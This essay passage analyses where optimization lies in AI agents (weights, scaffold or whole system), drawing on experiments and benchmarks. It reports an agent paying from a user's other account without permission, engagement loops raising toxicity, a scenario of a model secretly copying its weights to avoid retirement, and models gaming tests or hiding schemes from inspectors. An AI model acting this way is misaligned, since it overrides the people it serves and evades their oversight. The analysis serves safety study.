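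The best-known experiment does contain a selection step. GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories in the style of four news organizations. GPT-3.5, standing in for Twitter's users, compared each new tweet with the previous one and picked the more engaging, which went into the next prompt. Engagement and toxicity both rose. One series about a deadly crowd crush in South Korea began with a call to pray for the victims. By the end, the tweets blamed the country's leaders and told readers their city could be next. Average toxicity stayed low, at roughly 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. It still rose, but less, when the prompt asked for non-toxic tweets. When Pan repeated the experiment with three Claude 3 models, the effect was worse in larger models.

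A test with simulated software tools comes closer to feedback alone, because its code never compared options. Pan's agents worked on 144 tasks, such as paying a bill, while the simulator made some of their commands fail. In one run, GPT-3.5 had to send someone $332, but the account held too little money. It tried to add $1,000 and got another error. It then listed the user's accounts and paid from a different one without asking.

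GPT-4 rated the severity of the agents' violations of the user's unstated constraints, and severity tended to rise after each error. This might be because later steps in a task are riskier anyway, but GPT-3.5 also committed more violations when Pan raised the chance that a command would fail, which suggests that the errors contribute. He also reports that the agents' cumulative helpfulness rises with each round of errors, but this total adds the scores of more tasks each round, so it could not have fallen. It shows only that the agents completed some tasks despite the errors.

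Pan adds in the dissertation's introduction that feedback loops later led to misalignment in two products, xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If so, the effect also occurs outside simulations, which Pan admits lack the richness of real environments.

### How the model supplies the selection

In Pan's example, an error message changes a model's probabilities. The model first assigns 99% to sending the money and 1% to doing nothing. After the message "insufficient balance", it assigns 80% to adding money and 20% to doing nothing.

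The prompt implies an objective, to pay the bill, and the error message shows that the bill is still unpaid. The model has learned from many texts in which people with unpaid bills look for money elsewhere, so it gives a high probability to doing that. The model has therefore narrowed the options before it writes anything, whereas in the restaurant loop the code narrowed three options down to one.

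This kind of feedback can be more powerful than selection by code. Selection could never have returned the step of adding money, because the probability of that step started at zero. This kind of feedback is also harder to inspect. A programmer can read a scoring function and notice that it leaves out the user's other account, but in Pan's loops the model infers both the objective and the limits on how to reach it from the prompt.

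This only works if the model is good enough. In 2023, AutoGPT also returned every result to its model, but it still got stuck repeating searches. Pan's models had all been trained further after learning to predict text, so his results don't establish how a base model would behave. I expect a weaker version of the effect, because a base model learns from the same stories about unpaid bills.

A control could test how much the feedback contributes by secretly shuffling the like counts among the tweets before the model sees them. If the tweets still become as engaging as they did with the real counts, the improvement comes from the model's existing idea of an engaging tweet, and the loop isn't using the results to improve them.

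### Loops without a task

The prompt can also omit the objective. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, and reported the results in May 2025 in the model's system card (a document published with a new model). Kyle Fish, who set up the conversations, said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that nearly all of them moved from consciousness and philosophy to spirals of gratitude, and then to something like spiritual bliss. One transcript contains 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic had not trained the model to produce this pattern.

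The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a task or role. In one test, Claude Opus 4 began by planning a dark-web criminal network for an auditor and ended with Buddhist phrases about emptiness.

Anthropic calls this state an attractor, meaning one that a process keeps returning to. A small bias is enough to create one if the process repeats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to having an AI copy a picture, then copy the copy, and so on until the result is a grotesque caricature. Suppose each reply moves a conversation's tone a tenth of the remaining distance towards the tone the model is biased towards. After seven replies it has gone 52% of the way, and after thirty, 96%. The opening topic then hardly matters, although no step involved planning for the end.

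The theme also depends on the model. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), and performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%). *Section 7* of the same summary lists uncertainty as Mythos Preview's usual theme (50%) and reports that 55% of its conversations ended in coherent discussion of the conversation itself. The loop was the same each time, so the differences in theme must come from the models and their training.

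### Telling an attractor from a goal

A marble in a bowl meets Flint's definition because it returns to the same place after a push, so a system can meet the definition without choosing its outputs for their consequences. A better test is to block the system's usual route and see whether it takes a detour it would otherwise avoid.

When two copies of Claude talk to each other, the code relaying their messages could replace every message about consciousness with one about tax law, unless one of the copies first solves twenty long sums. The prompt would explain this rule to both. If the copies are only drifting toward consciousness as a topic, they will discuss tax law, and perhaps drift back once the replacements stop. If talking about consciousness is a goal, they should do the sums, and stop doing them when the rule changes and the sums no longer help.

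Nobody seems to have run this test, but one of Anthropic's results is relevant. A pair of copies pursuing bliss would have had a reason to continue the conversation, but when the copies could end it, they did so at turn 7 on average. Nautilus reports that they typically reached a natural conclusion without any apparent bliss.

Some agents without a task do behave more like the second pair. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents could store notes and message a person, and were told in their prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The agent gave itself a project in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on its own behaviour in four, and philosophized about its nature in seven.

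One agent built on OpenAI's o3 decided to study ant colonies. It designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a warning scent, then wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run code, so it worked through the program in writing, found four bugs and planned to fix them. Drift alone does not explain this sequence, because each step served a later one.

The prompt still gave the agent some direction. It described an agent "designed for continuous exploration", told it to choose what to explore, and had it leave a note for its next cycle. GPT-5 and o3 took on projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized in all three of its own. Szeider thinks these habits probably reflect training data and biases in the models. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue after its session, but with ten cycles and few tools, they had little opportunity to.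 All six models had been through reward training, so neither these runs nor Anthropic's conversations show how a pure predictor would behave in an undirected loop.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A pure predictor could still influence the world through its predictions. Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes the probability q that a bank will fail this month. If q is 50% or less, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 10%. If q is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and it fails with probability 99%. Write g(q) for the true probability once the forecast is public. A prediction is self-confirming if

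g(q) = q.

This bank has two self-confirming forecasts, 10% and 99%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but under the −log P loss used to train language models, the 10% forecast has an average loss of 0.33 nats and the 99% forecast has only 0.06, because a bank run makes the outcome nearly certain. A forecaster that chose its forecasts to minimize this loss would therefore predict 99% and cause the run.

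From this, some people conclude that training for accuracy favours predictors that make the world easier to predict. Whether it does depends on how the training computes the loss:

| Training method | What happens to a forecaster that starts at 10% |
|---|---|
| Compare its forecasts with old records | It stays at 10%, because no forecast can change the records |
| Publish its forecasts, then retrain it on the new records | It stays at 10%, because 10% of banks fail |
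| Publish many different forecasts and reinforce those with the lowest loss | It moves to 99% |

Only the third method rewards influence. The second treats each outcome as given and adjusts the forecast to match, so it never compares that outcome with what would have happened after a different forecast. It can still lead to disaster by accident, as when a forecaster that starts by predicting a 60% chance of bank failure causes a run, learns that banks nearly always fail, and settles at 99%.

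Base models learn by the first method, or by something like the second once their training text includes the output of earlier models. The third is reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward. A company could also use the third method unintentionally by releasing several predictors and keeping the most accurate one, which would reintroduce selection at the level of whole predictors.

A planner that developed inside a predictor, as in Christiano's third route, could get around this distinction by predicting accurately during training and steering events later. But a half-formed planner would sometimes mistake training for deployment and sacrifice accuracy to influence events, and training would then weaken it. It is an open question whether a planner could become competent before that happened.

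### Predictors as active inference agents

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that explains both perception and action as ways for living things to reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. People choose the coat because some of their predictions hardly change, and these fixed priors act as wants. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), an active inference agent assumes that its goals have been achieved and infers which actions would most probably have led there. This is close to Christiano's second route, where people condition a model on an outcome.

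*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) applies the theory to language models. Training a model on text corresponds to perception. The model's outputs are actions, since people publish them, follow their advice and feed them to other software. The effects of these outputs rarely get back to the model, which keeps it from being a full active inference system. Once they do, Kulveit and Hadshar expect training to favor computations that reduce error by changing the world's text, as well as computations that predict it better.

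Suppose a model finds a very clear way to explain a formula. Many users learn the explanation, and it gets into papers and blogs. The next model trains on those pages, so training reinforces the computation that produces this explanation. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that the model doesn't have to want anything for this to happen.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, list three ways to close the loop, from loosest to tightest. Developers can train the next model on web pages that contain the previous model's output, fine-tune on users' conversations, or update the model continuously while people use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push developers towards tighter loops, since customers want models that adapt quickly.

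The argument is weakest where it claims that models will pull the world towards their predictions. Retraining on new text, the second method in the table, doesn't reward influence. Suppose people use some phrase in 1% of sentences and a model uses it in 2%. If each model writes a fifth of its successor's training set, the next model learns a rate of 1.2% and the one after that 1.04%. The habit fades unless people adopt it or later training restores it. In the formula example, users passed on the explanation because it was clear, so they carried out the selection step that seemed to be missing.

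A 2026 version of the argument relies on the scaffold instead of retraining. When a model in a loop writes "I message the Thai restaurant", the code sends the message, so the prediction comes true because the model made it. On this view, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions, such as "I will have a table tonight" but not "the sun will rise". The model also has to deal with people who are trying to predict it, which gives it a reason to learn to predict itself.

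The evidence for accurate self-prediction is mixed at best. In one of Szeider's runs, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. The coin-toss test described earlier is better evidence for something like fixed priors, at least after reward training.

The 2026 definition of a goal is also too broad. A weak chess player may expect to lose, and may lose because of her own moves, but losing isn't her goal. The detour test classifies this case correctly. If her opponent blunders and she sees an easy win, she will take it, whereas a player whose goal was to lose would look for another way to lose.

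## Where the optimizer is: weights, scaffold or whole system

The detour test can show that a system has a goal, but not which part of the system does the optimizing. When the restaurant loop finds a table, the optimizer could be the model that suggested the restaurants, the code that picked one, or only the two together, and each of these answers has defenders.

### In the weights

Yudkowsky and Soares place the optimizer in the model and see the loop as only connecting it to the world. In their view, the hard part of achieving something is finding actions that will work, and a model that outputs such actions has already found them.

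Their case is strongest for an agent whose code doesn't compare options. Suppose a program carries out whatever command a model writes, and the model's first command creates an empty folder that isn't needed until step thirty. The model could have written thousands of other commands, and the code didn't choose among them, so the choice came from the weights or from the people whose work the model learned to copy. The chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search shows that weights can contain a lot of planning.

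In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon finds it suggestive that an AI that acts and an oracle that only outputs plans have the same problem. If the danger remains when everything around the search changes, it probably comes from the search itself.

None of this requires the model to feel anything. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post critical of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarizes their position as saying that an AI has no wants of its own, but people can reason about it as though it did. This makes it easier to find wants in a machine but harder to assign them to one component. If wanting a table only means behaving like something that wants one, the restaurant loop wants a table, but a single call to its model doesn't, because it only produces a list of restaurants.

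For a pure predictor, the claim that the optimizer is in the weights is only as strong as premise 1. If one proposal in a million would work and a test suite picks it out, the plan was in the weights only as one of the many outputs they could produce.

### In the scaffold

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call programs like the restaurant loop language agents. A language agent stores its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in files as ordinary sentences, and the code determines the role of each one. For example, a sentence works as a desire because the code includes it in every prompt for a plan. The model does most of the reasoning, but it has no desires and starts each call with only the text it receives.

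Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short text about their job, relationships and goals. The code keeps a list of everything the resident observes, has the model rate each entry's importance, and gives it the important ones when it plans the resident's next day. The model also adds general conclusions about the resident's values and relationships to the list. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day trying to win people over, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

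The same model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, ran all the residents. It had been through reward training, so Smallville doesn't test a pure predictor. But Smallville is still good evidence for the scaffold answer, because Sam and his neighbours had identical weights and the text made him a candidate and them voters.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is good news for safety. In an earlier experiment, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick over instead. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and its model has enough common sense to reject that plan. People can also read the agent's goal in its files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 10% estimate of the chance that people lose control of a human-level AI, with catastrophic results. They calculate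 that language agents could reduce this to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more modest assumptions. The reductions are their own guesses, so the numbers illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it.

They also consider the worry that a future model might have its own goals and work them into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They answer that the model gets no information about how the agent works, or even that its outputs control one. The model also has no memory between calls, so a long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's files, where anybody could read it.

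This reply works well for a pure predictor, which has no scheme to hide unless it is writing as a character who has one, but less well for the coding agents of 2026. Their prompts usually describe the tools available, and a log of six failed attempts to fix the same bug is a strong hint that the model is in a loop. A scheme also doesn't have to be stored in the files, because the same model can work it out again on each call if it sees much the same situation.

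*Context Engineering* (2026) puts the scaffold answer more bluntly, calling the model a brain without hands and arguing that developers can swap it while the agent persists, with the same tools, memory and policies. This fairly describes the agent's goal, but not its ability. *Context Engineering* itself warns that a prompt that works very well with one model may give unpredictable results with a smaller one, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the surrounding code as necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent. With a much weaker model, Sam Moore would still have the goal of winning the election in his file, but he might never speak to a voter.

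A goal in a file also does nothing until the code passes it to the model. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a formal model of scaffolds in which a stored item is active only while it is in the agent's current prompt, retrieved documents or settings. An agent can have a privacy policy on disk and fail to follow it because the code never retrieves it. To find out what an agent is pursuing, one therefore has to read its files and check which parts of them reach the model.

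### In the whole system

In the paperclip story in Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the system gets better at its task while the model and the original script stay the same: "it is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model".

Veedrac compares this with human history. Evolution produced individuals, and individuals formed companies and countries, which also optimize. People can now make dangerous viruses mostly because people and institutions were pursuing other things, not because anyone discovered DNA as part of a long plan to end humanity.

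In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) makes a more careful case that an organization can be an agent over and above its members. He requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A firm can meet all three conditions. List argues that social scientists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to believe they are agents.

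He also cites mathematical results showing that a group can hold a view that no member shares. Suppose a firm's rule is to open a factory if demand will grow, the site is safe and the loan is affordable. Three directors vote on each question separately.

| | Demand will grow | The site is safe | The loan is affordable | Open the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
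| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

The firm opens a factory that all three directors oppose, because the votes and the rule together determine the result. Nobody could work out the firm's decision by interviewing the directors one at a time, or from the rule alone. A loop can do the same if it puts each question to several model calls and acts on the majority answers.

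The analogy with firms is imperfect, because directors are themselves agents and calls to a predictor need not be. If the calls aren't agents, it is more natural to treat the whole loop as the agent, since there are no smaller agents to credit instead. But List's argument depends on agency being indispensable to the explanation. For a loop as short as the restaurant one, a programmer could explain each booking from the log and the scores without attributing goals to the system.

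Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions whether groups really exist and contrasts List's account with one in which individuals synchronize their intentions. If groups are only synchronized individuals, the comparison with firms does not support the whole-system answer.

### Four criteria

The three answers seem to conflict partly because their defenders are looking at different things. It helps to replace the question of where the optimizer is with four narrower ones:

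1. Where does the system compare options?
2. Where is its goal?
3. What would someone have to replace to give it a different goal?
4. Would it act differently if its actions affected the world differently?

In the restaurant loop, the model estimates each option's chances and the code picks the highest, so the comparison happens in two places. The loop's goal is in the log's first line and the scoring question, and rewriting those is enough to change the goal.

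### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

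Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The causal diagram has three circles with arrows running from left to right. The first circle is the mouse's choice to go left or right, the second is the square where it ends up, and the third is whether it gets the cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the opposite square a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

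0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30.

Above each circle, Kenton and colleagues draw another for the rule behind it: how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is, or where the cheese usually is. The experimenter changes one rule, lets the mouse learn about the change and sees whether its choice changes. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants it will go left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should also choose left, since it will probably slide to the right. Whenever the mouse's choice changes, they draw an arrow from the changed rule to the rule for how the mouse chooses.

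Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese, it stops reacting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. If its choice no longer affects where it goes, it has no reason to react when the cheese moves. A system that reacted the same way even when its output had no effect would not be choosing that output for its consequences.

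To apply this to the restaurant loop, suppose the restaurant's website has a green button that books a table and a red one that cancels. Someone swaps their functions and notes the swap in the log. The model's estimate for the green button falls, its estimate for the red one rises, and the code presses red. Now suppose the note also says that the website is down and neither button does anything. Both estimates fall to about zero, whichever button is supposed to book, and the code presses the first one in the list. So the loop had been choosing the button for its effect.

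The model's forecasts also changed when the buttons were swapped. But a pure predictor would make the same forecasts for the same text even if no program used them, so it does not choose them for their effects. By this criterion, the loop is an agent but the predictor inside it is not.

The test gives less obvious results for systems that can't learn about a change. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learners the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished network, with its weights frozen, generally doesn't. Language models are unusual because, although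 their weights are frozen too, a sentence in the prompt can change their behavior in a way that would otherwise take retraining.

The answer also depends on how finely one divides the system. Some reinforcement learners consist of a critic, which forecasts the reward for each action, and an actor, which picks the action with the highest forecast. The restaurant loop has the same structure, with the model as the critic and the code as the actor. When Kenton and colleagues treat the two parts separately, they find two agents. The critic aims to forecast accurately and the actor aims to pick the action the critic rates highest, so neither aims at reward, although the whole system does. An analyst who counts only the critic as an agent can wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. A coarser diagram that combines the two parts avoids this mistake.

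### The criteria applied to four systems

| System | Where it compares options | Where its goal is | What to replace to change the goal | Does it adapt if its actions have different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N with a test suite | In the code that runs the tests | The tests and the prompt | The tests, and usually the prompt | Yes, if the tests detect the difference |
| Robot planner with a world model | In the search code, using the model's forecasts | A photograph of the desired result | The photograph | Not until someone retrains the model |
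| Tool-using coding agent | Mostly in the model | The prompt and tests, and perhaps the weights | The prompt and tests, and perhaps the weights | Yes, if the difference shows up in its input |
| Person carrying out a model's plan | In the model, and then in the person's head | The person's head | The person's mind | Yes, if the person is paying attention |

The first system is an agent with respect to test results, but not with respect to customers. If the programming language changed so that the plus sign subtracted, different programs would pass the tests, so the code would return a different one. But if the returned program deleted customer records a week later, nothing in the loop would respond.

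The robot planner is the clearest optimizer of the four by the first three criteria, and it relies on a model trained purely to predict. But it fails the causal test. If someone rewired the arm so that commands to go left moved it right, the frozen model would presumably keep forecasting as before, and the arm would move away from the cup. The next camera image would record the arm's actual position, but the planner would still use the same wrong forecasts to choose its next move. The planner passes only if we count the people who would record new movements and retrain the model as part of the system.

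*SIA* (2026) divides an agent into the model, a fixed prompt describing the task, the code that carries out tool calls, the code that extracts the final answer, and a grader that computes the score. To give the coding agent a different task, a programmer would rewrite the prompt and replace the grader, and could leave most of the rest unchanged.

Coding agents run on reward-trained models, however, and reward training can leave habits that a new prompt doesn't remove. A model that has learned to get good scores by returning the expected test values may also do so on the new task. Replacing the prompt then changes the goal that people wrote, but not everything the system pursues. For a pure predictor, the second and third criteria are much more likely to agree.

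In the last system, a person asks a model for a plan and then carries it out. The model may have done all the work of finding the plan, which is the strongest reason to locate the optimizer in the weights. But the person can notice that the plan is failing, or decide against it, while the written plan stays the same. A person who follows every step without thinking loses that advantage and does the same thing as `carry_out`, only more slowly.

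### Is the question only verbal?

One can object that it doesn't matter which part we call the optimizer, because the model and the code do the optimizing together. For the restaurant loop, we know every line of code and every score, and calling the model, the code or both "the optimizer" doesn't change them.

The objection is right about the word, but people who choose one of the answers usually draw practical conclusions from it, such as which part to inspect. If the goal is in the scaffold, an inspector can read the files. If it is in the weights, the inspector has to study the network, and if it exists only in the combination, the inspector has to run the whole system and watch what it does.

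Kenton and colleagues give an example where inspecting one part of a system could mislead. Content recommenders may push people towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier worked with other researchers on a proposal to score recommendations by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of by actual clicks. They argued from a diagram of the system that it would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the user model learned from past clicks, its predictions already reflect how recommendations shift people's opinions, so the system would adapt to those shifts and could exploit them. Someone who inspected only the selection code could miss this, because the influence comes through the predictor.

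The answers also lead to different repairs. The firm would not have opened its factory if the directors had voted on the factory itself, so it could have avoided the mistake by changing only the voting rule. List describes a real organizational failure, the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Replacing one careless employee would probably not have made the company's ferries safe.

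The most important practical question is whether a safe model makes a safe system. Developers often test a model by describing a situation and asking what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers may not predict how agents built on the model behave. In their example, a questionnaire describes a situation in which the model's weights will be retired tomorrow and it has the access needed to copy itself secretly, then asks whether it will do so.

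An agent in the same position might instead receive colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's new version, and a folder with instructions for updating the company's models. Nobody would mention copying or ask a question, so the agent would have to work out for itself that a replacement is coming. Its output would also be a command that the scaffold carries out, rather than a yes or no.

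Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say the question is empirical and still open. Their example also doesn't show that agents behave worse than the questionnaires suggest, because the agent might either overlook the email or do something it would have refused to endorse in a questionnaire.

Even without that evidence, a safe model is not a reliable sign of a safe system. Every call in the factory example could answer its own question sensibly and recommend against opening the factory, and the system would still open it. An unsafe model can also be part of a safe system, since a model that would write harmful commands can do little damage through a scaffold that accepts only legal chess moves. A company that publishes a model's weights can therefore test the model in the scaffolds it thinks of, but not in all the ones that other people will write.

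## Experiments that swap the model or the scaffold

A company can put a new model into an old scaffold, or an old model into a new scaffold, and compare it with the original system on the same tasks. This shows how much the results change when only the model or only the scaffold changes, but it doesn't settle which part is the optimizer.

### One loop, many models

mini-SWE-agent is about as simple as a coding agent can be. The agent itself takes about 100 lines of Python, with roughly another 100 for everything else. It finds the shell command in the model's output, runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. It never compares options, so it provides execution and feedback but no search.

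SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, has a leaderboard where every model runs in this loop without special tools. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 65% of the problems this way, while more elaborate agents reached about 70%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports 59.9% for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. The project's documentation, *Mini-SWE-agent scores up to 74% on SWE-bench*, now claims more than 74%, so better models have since raised the score by more than elaborate scaffolds did in 2025.

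The loop is no cleverer than AutoGPT's was in 2023, and most of the progress since then probably comes from the models. (Programming problems with clear tests also suit an agent better than AutoGPT's open-ended goals did. And because the solutions are public, newer models may have seen some of them in training.)

Models differ far more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the goal by exploring and then reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. ARC Prize, which created the test, runs the models in a deliberately plain scaffold. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026. If the scaffold stayed essentially the same, nearly all of this rise came from the models.

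### One model, several scaffolds

For a long time, few people ran such comparisons. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed a list of agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run at least four leading models in the same scaffold. It then reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about \$40,000.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger version of these data, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. They estimated how reliably a ranking would hold under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold), and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models alone. So the leaderboard can establish that model A in scaffold X beats model B in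 scaffold Y, but it often can't establish that A is better than B.

Adding tasks barely helps. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n),

where σ²_M is the variance between models that persists in any scaffold, σ²_MA is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, a single scaffold can't give more than 0.5, however many tasks the testers add, while four scaffolds allow 0.8. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability from 0.148 only to 0.153.

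It is unclear from the data whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in overall performance. Hardy and colleagues put the probability at 84% that scaffolds make the larger difference on individual tasks. A scaffold can thus change which problems a model solves without raising its total. A harness built for a few ARC-AGI-3 games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

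These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. For Online Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds is 0.15, with a plausible range of almost 0 to 0.58.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness leaves the model to choose which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls, and it summarizes long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons:

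| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores differ by 35.9 points. The higher-scoring harness also cost less, about \$17,300 compared with \$26,100.

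ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness is for comparing all models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter is for measuring how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those minimal conditions.

OpenAI had described the likely mechanism two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth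 as many tokens. ARC Prize responded that official scores leave out such settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

As described, neither setting adds search or any knowledge of the games. They give the model back its own text or a summary of it. So although only the code changed, it is hard to credit the code with the large improvement. OpenAI also says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness removes something they were trained to rely on. A base model has had no such training, so the same settings might help it much less.

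Retained reasoning is probably not the whole explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. At the "none" setting, there should be little reasoning to retain.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model execute code. Astra wrote its own search algorithms, planners and models of each game. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. Here the model built much of the scaffold itself, as later calls do in Veedrac's paperclip story. The search took place in code that the weights had produced minutes before, not in the weights themselves.

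### A mathematics system and the model inside it

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician has a far more elaborate scaffold. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that divides a problem into several lines of work. Each line has its own coordinator, which can search the literature and hand programming to other agents. Rules written in ordinary code prevent a programming agent from marking its work as finished until the tests pass and a reviewing agent accepts it. They also require every reviewer to approve a report.

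Epoch AI tested the system on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and entered the questions itself so that the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model most of its agents run on, had scored 19% on its own. The system solved three problems no earlier system had solved, but failed on two that others had.

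However, the comparison changes more than the scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Epoch's harness, which allows Python but limits the number of tokens. The co-mathematician had its own tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem. It can also pass problems to Gemini Deep Think, which did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on DeepMind's internal test. Some of the 29 points therefore come from more computation and possibly from a stronger model.

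DeepMind's examples suggest that the tools and reviews contributed. The system solved one problem about tilings by turning it into a logic puzzle for an existing solver, while the models alone tried to solve it by pure theory. The system's approach takes a lot of programming and testing. In another problem, the reviewers found errors of the kind the models alone had made, and the system corrected them.

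When an agent can't repair a flawed proof, repeated rounds of review also sometimes produce a version whose flaw the reviewer no longer detects, though the paper calls this rare. Any selection with an imperfect verifier has the same problem, but here the reviewer's feedback guides the revisions that lead to the undetected flaw.

### Why the credit can't be divided

It is tempting to conclude that the scaffold is responsible for 29 of the co-mathematician's 48 points, or 60%. But even a perfectly controlled experiment wouldn't justify such a share. Suppose we test a weak and a strong model on 100 tasks, with one call each and then in a loop:

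| | One call | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 solved | 15 solved |
| Strong model | 30 solved | 80 solved |

The strong model in a loop solves 70 more tasks than the weak model with one call. If we add the loop first, the loop accounts for 5 of these tasks and the better model for 65. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 20 and the loop for 50. The loop's share is therefore 7% or 71%, and the table gives no reason to prefer either order. Averaging the two orders gives the loop 27.5 tasks and the model 42.5, but this is a convention for sharing credit rather than an experimental finding.

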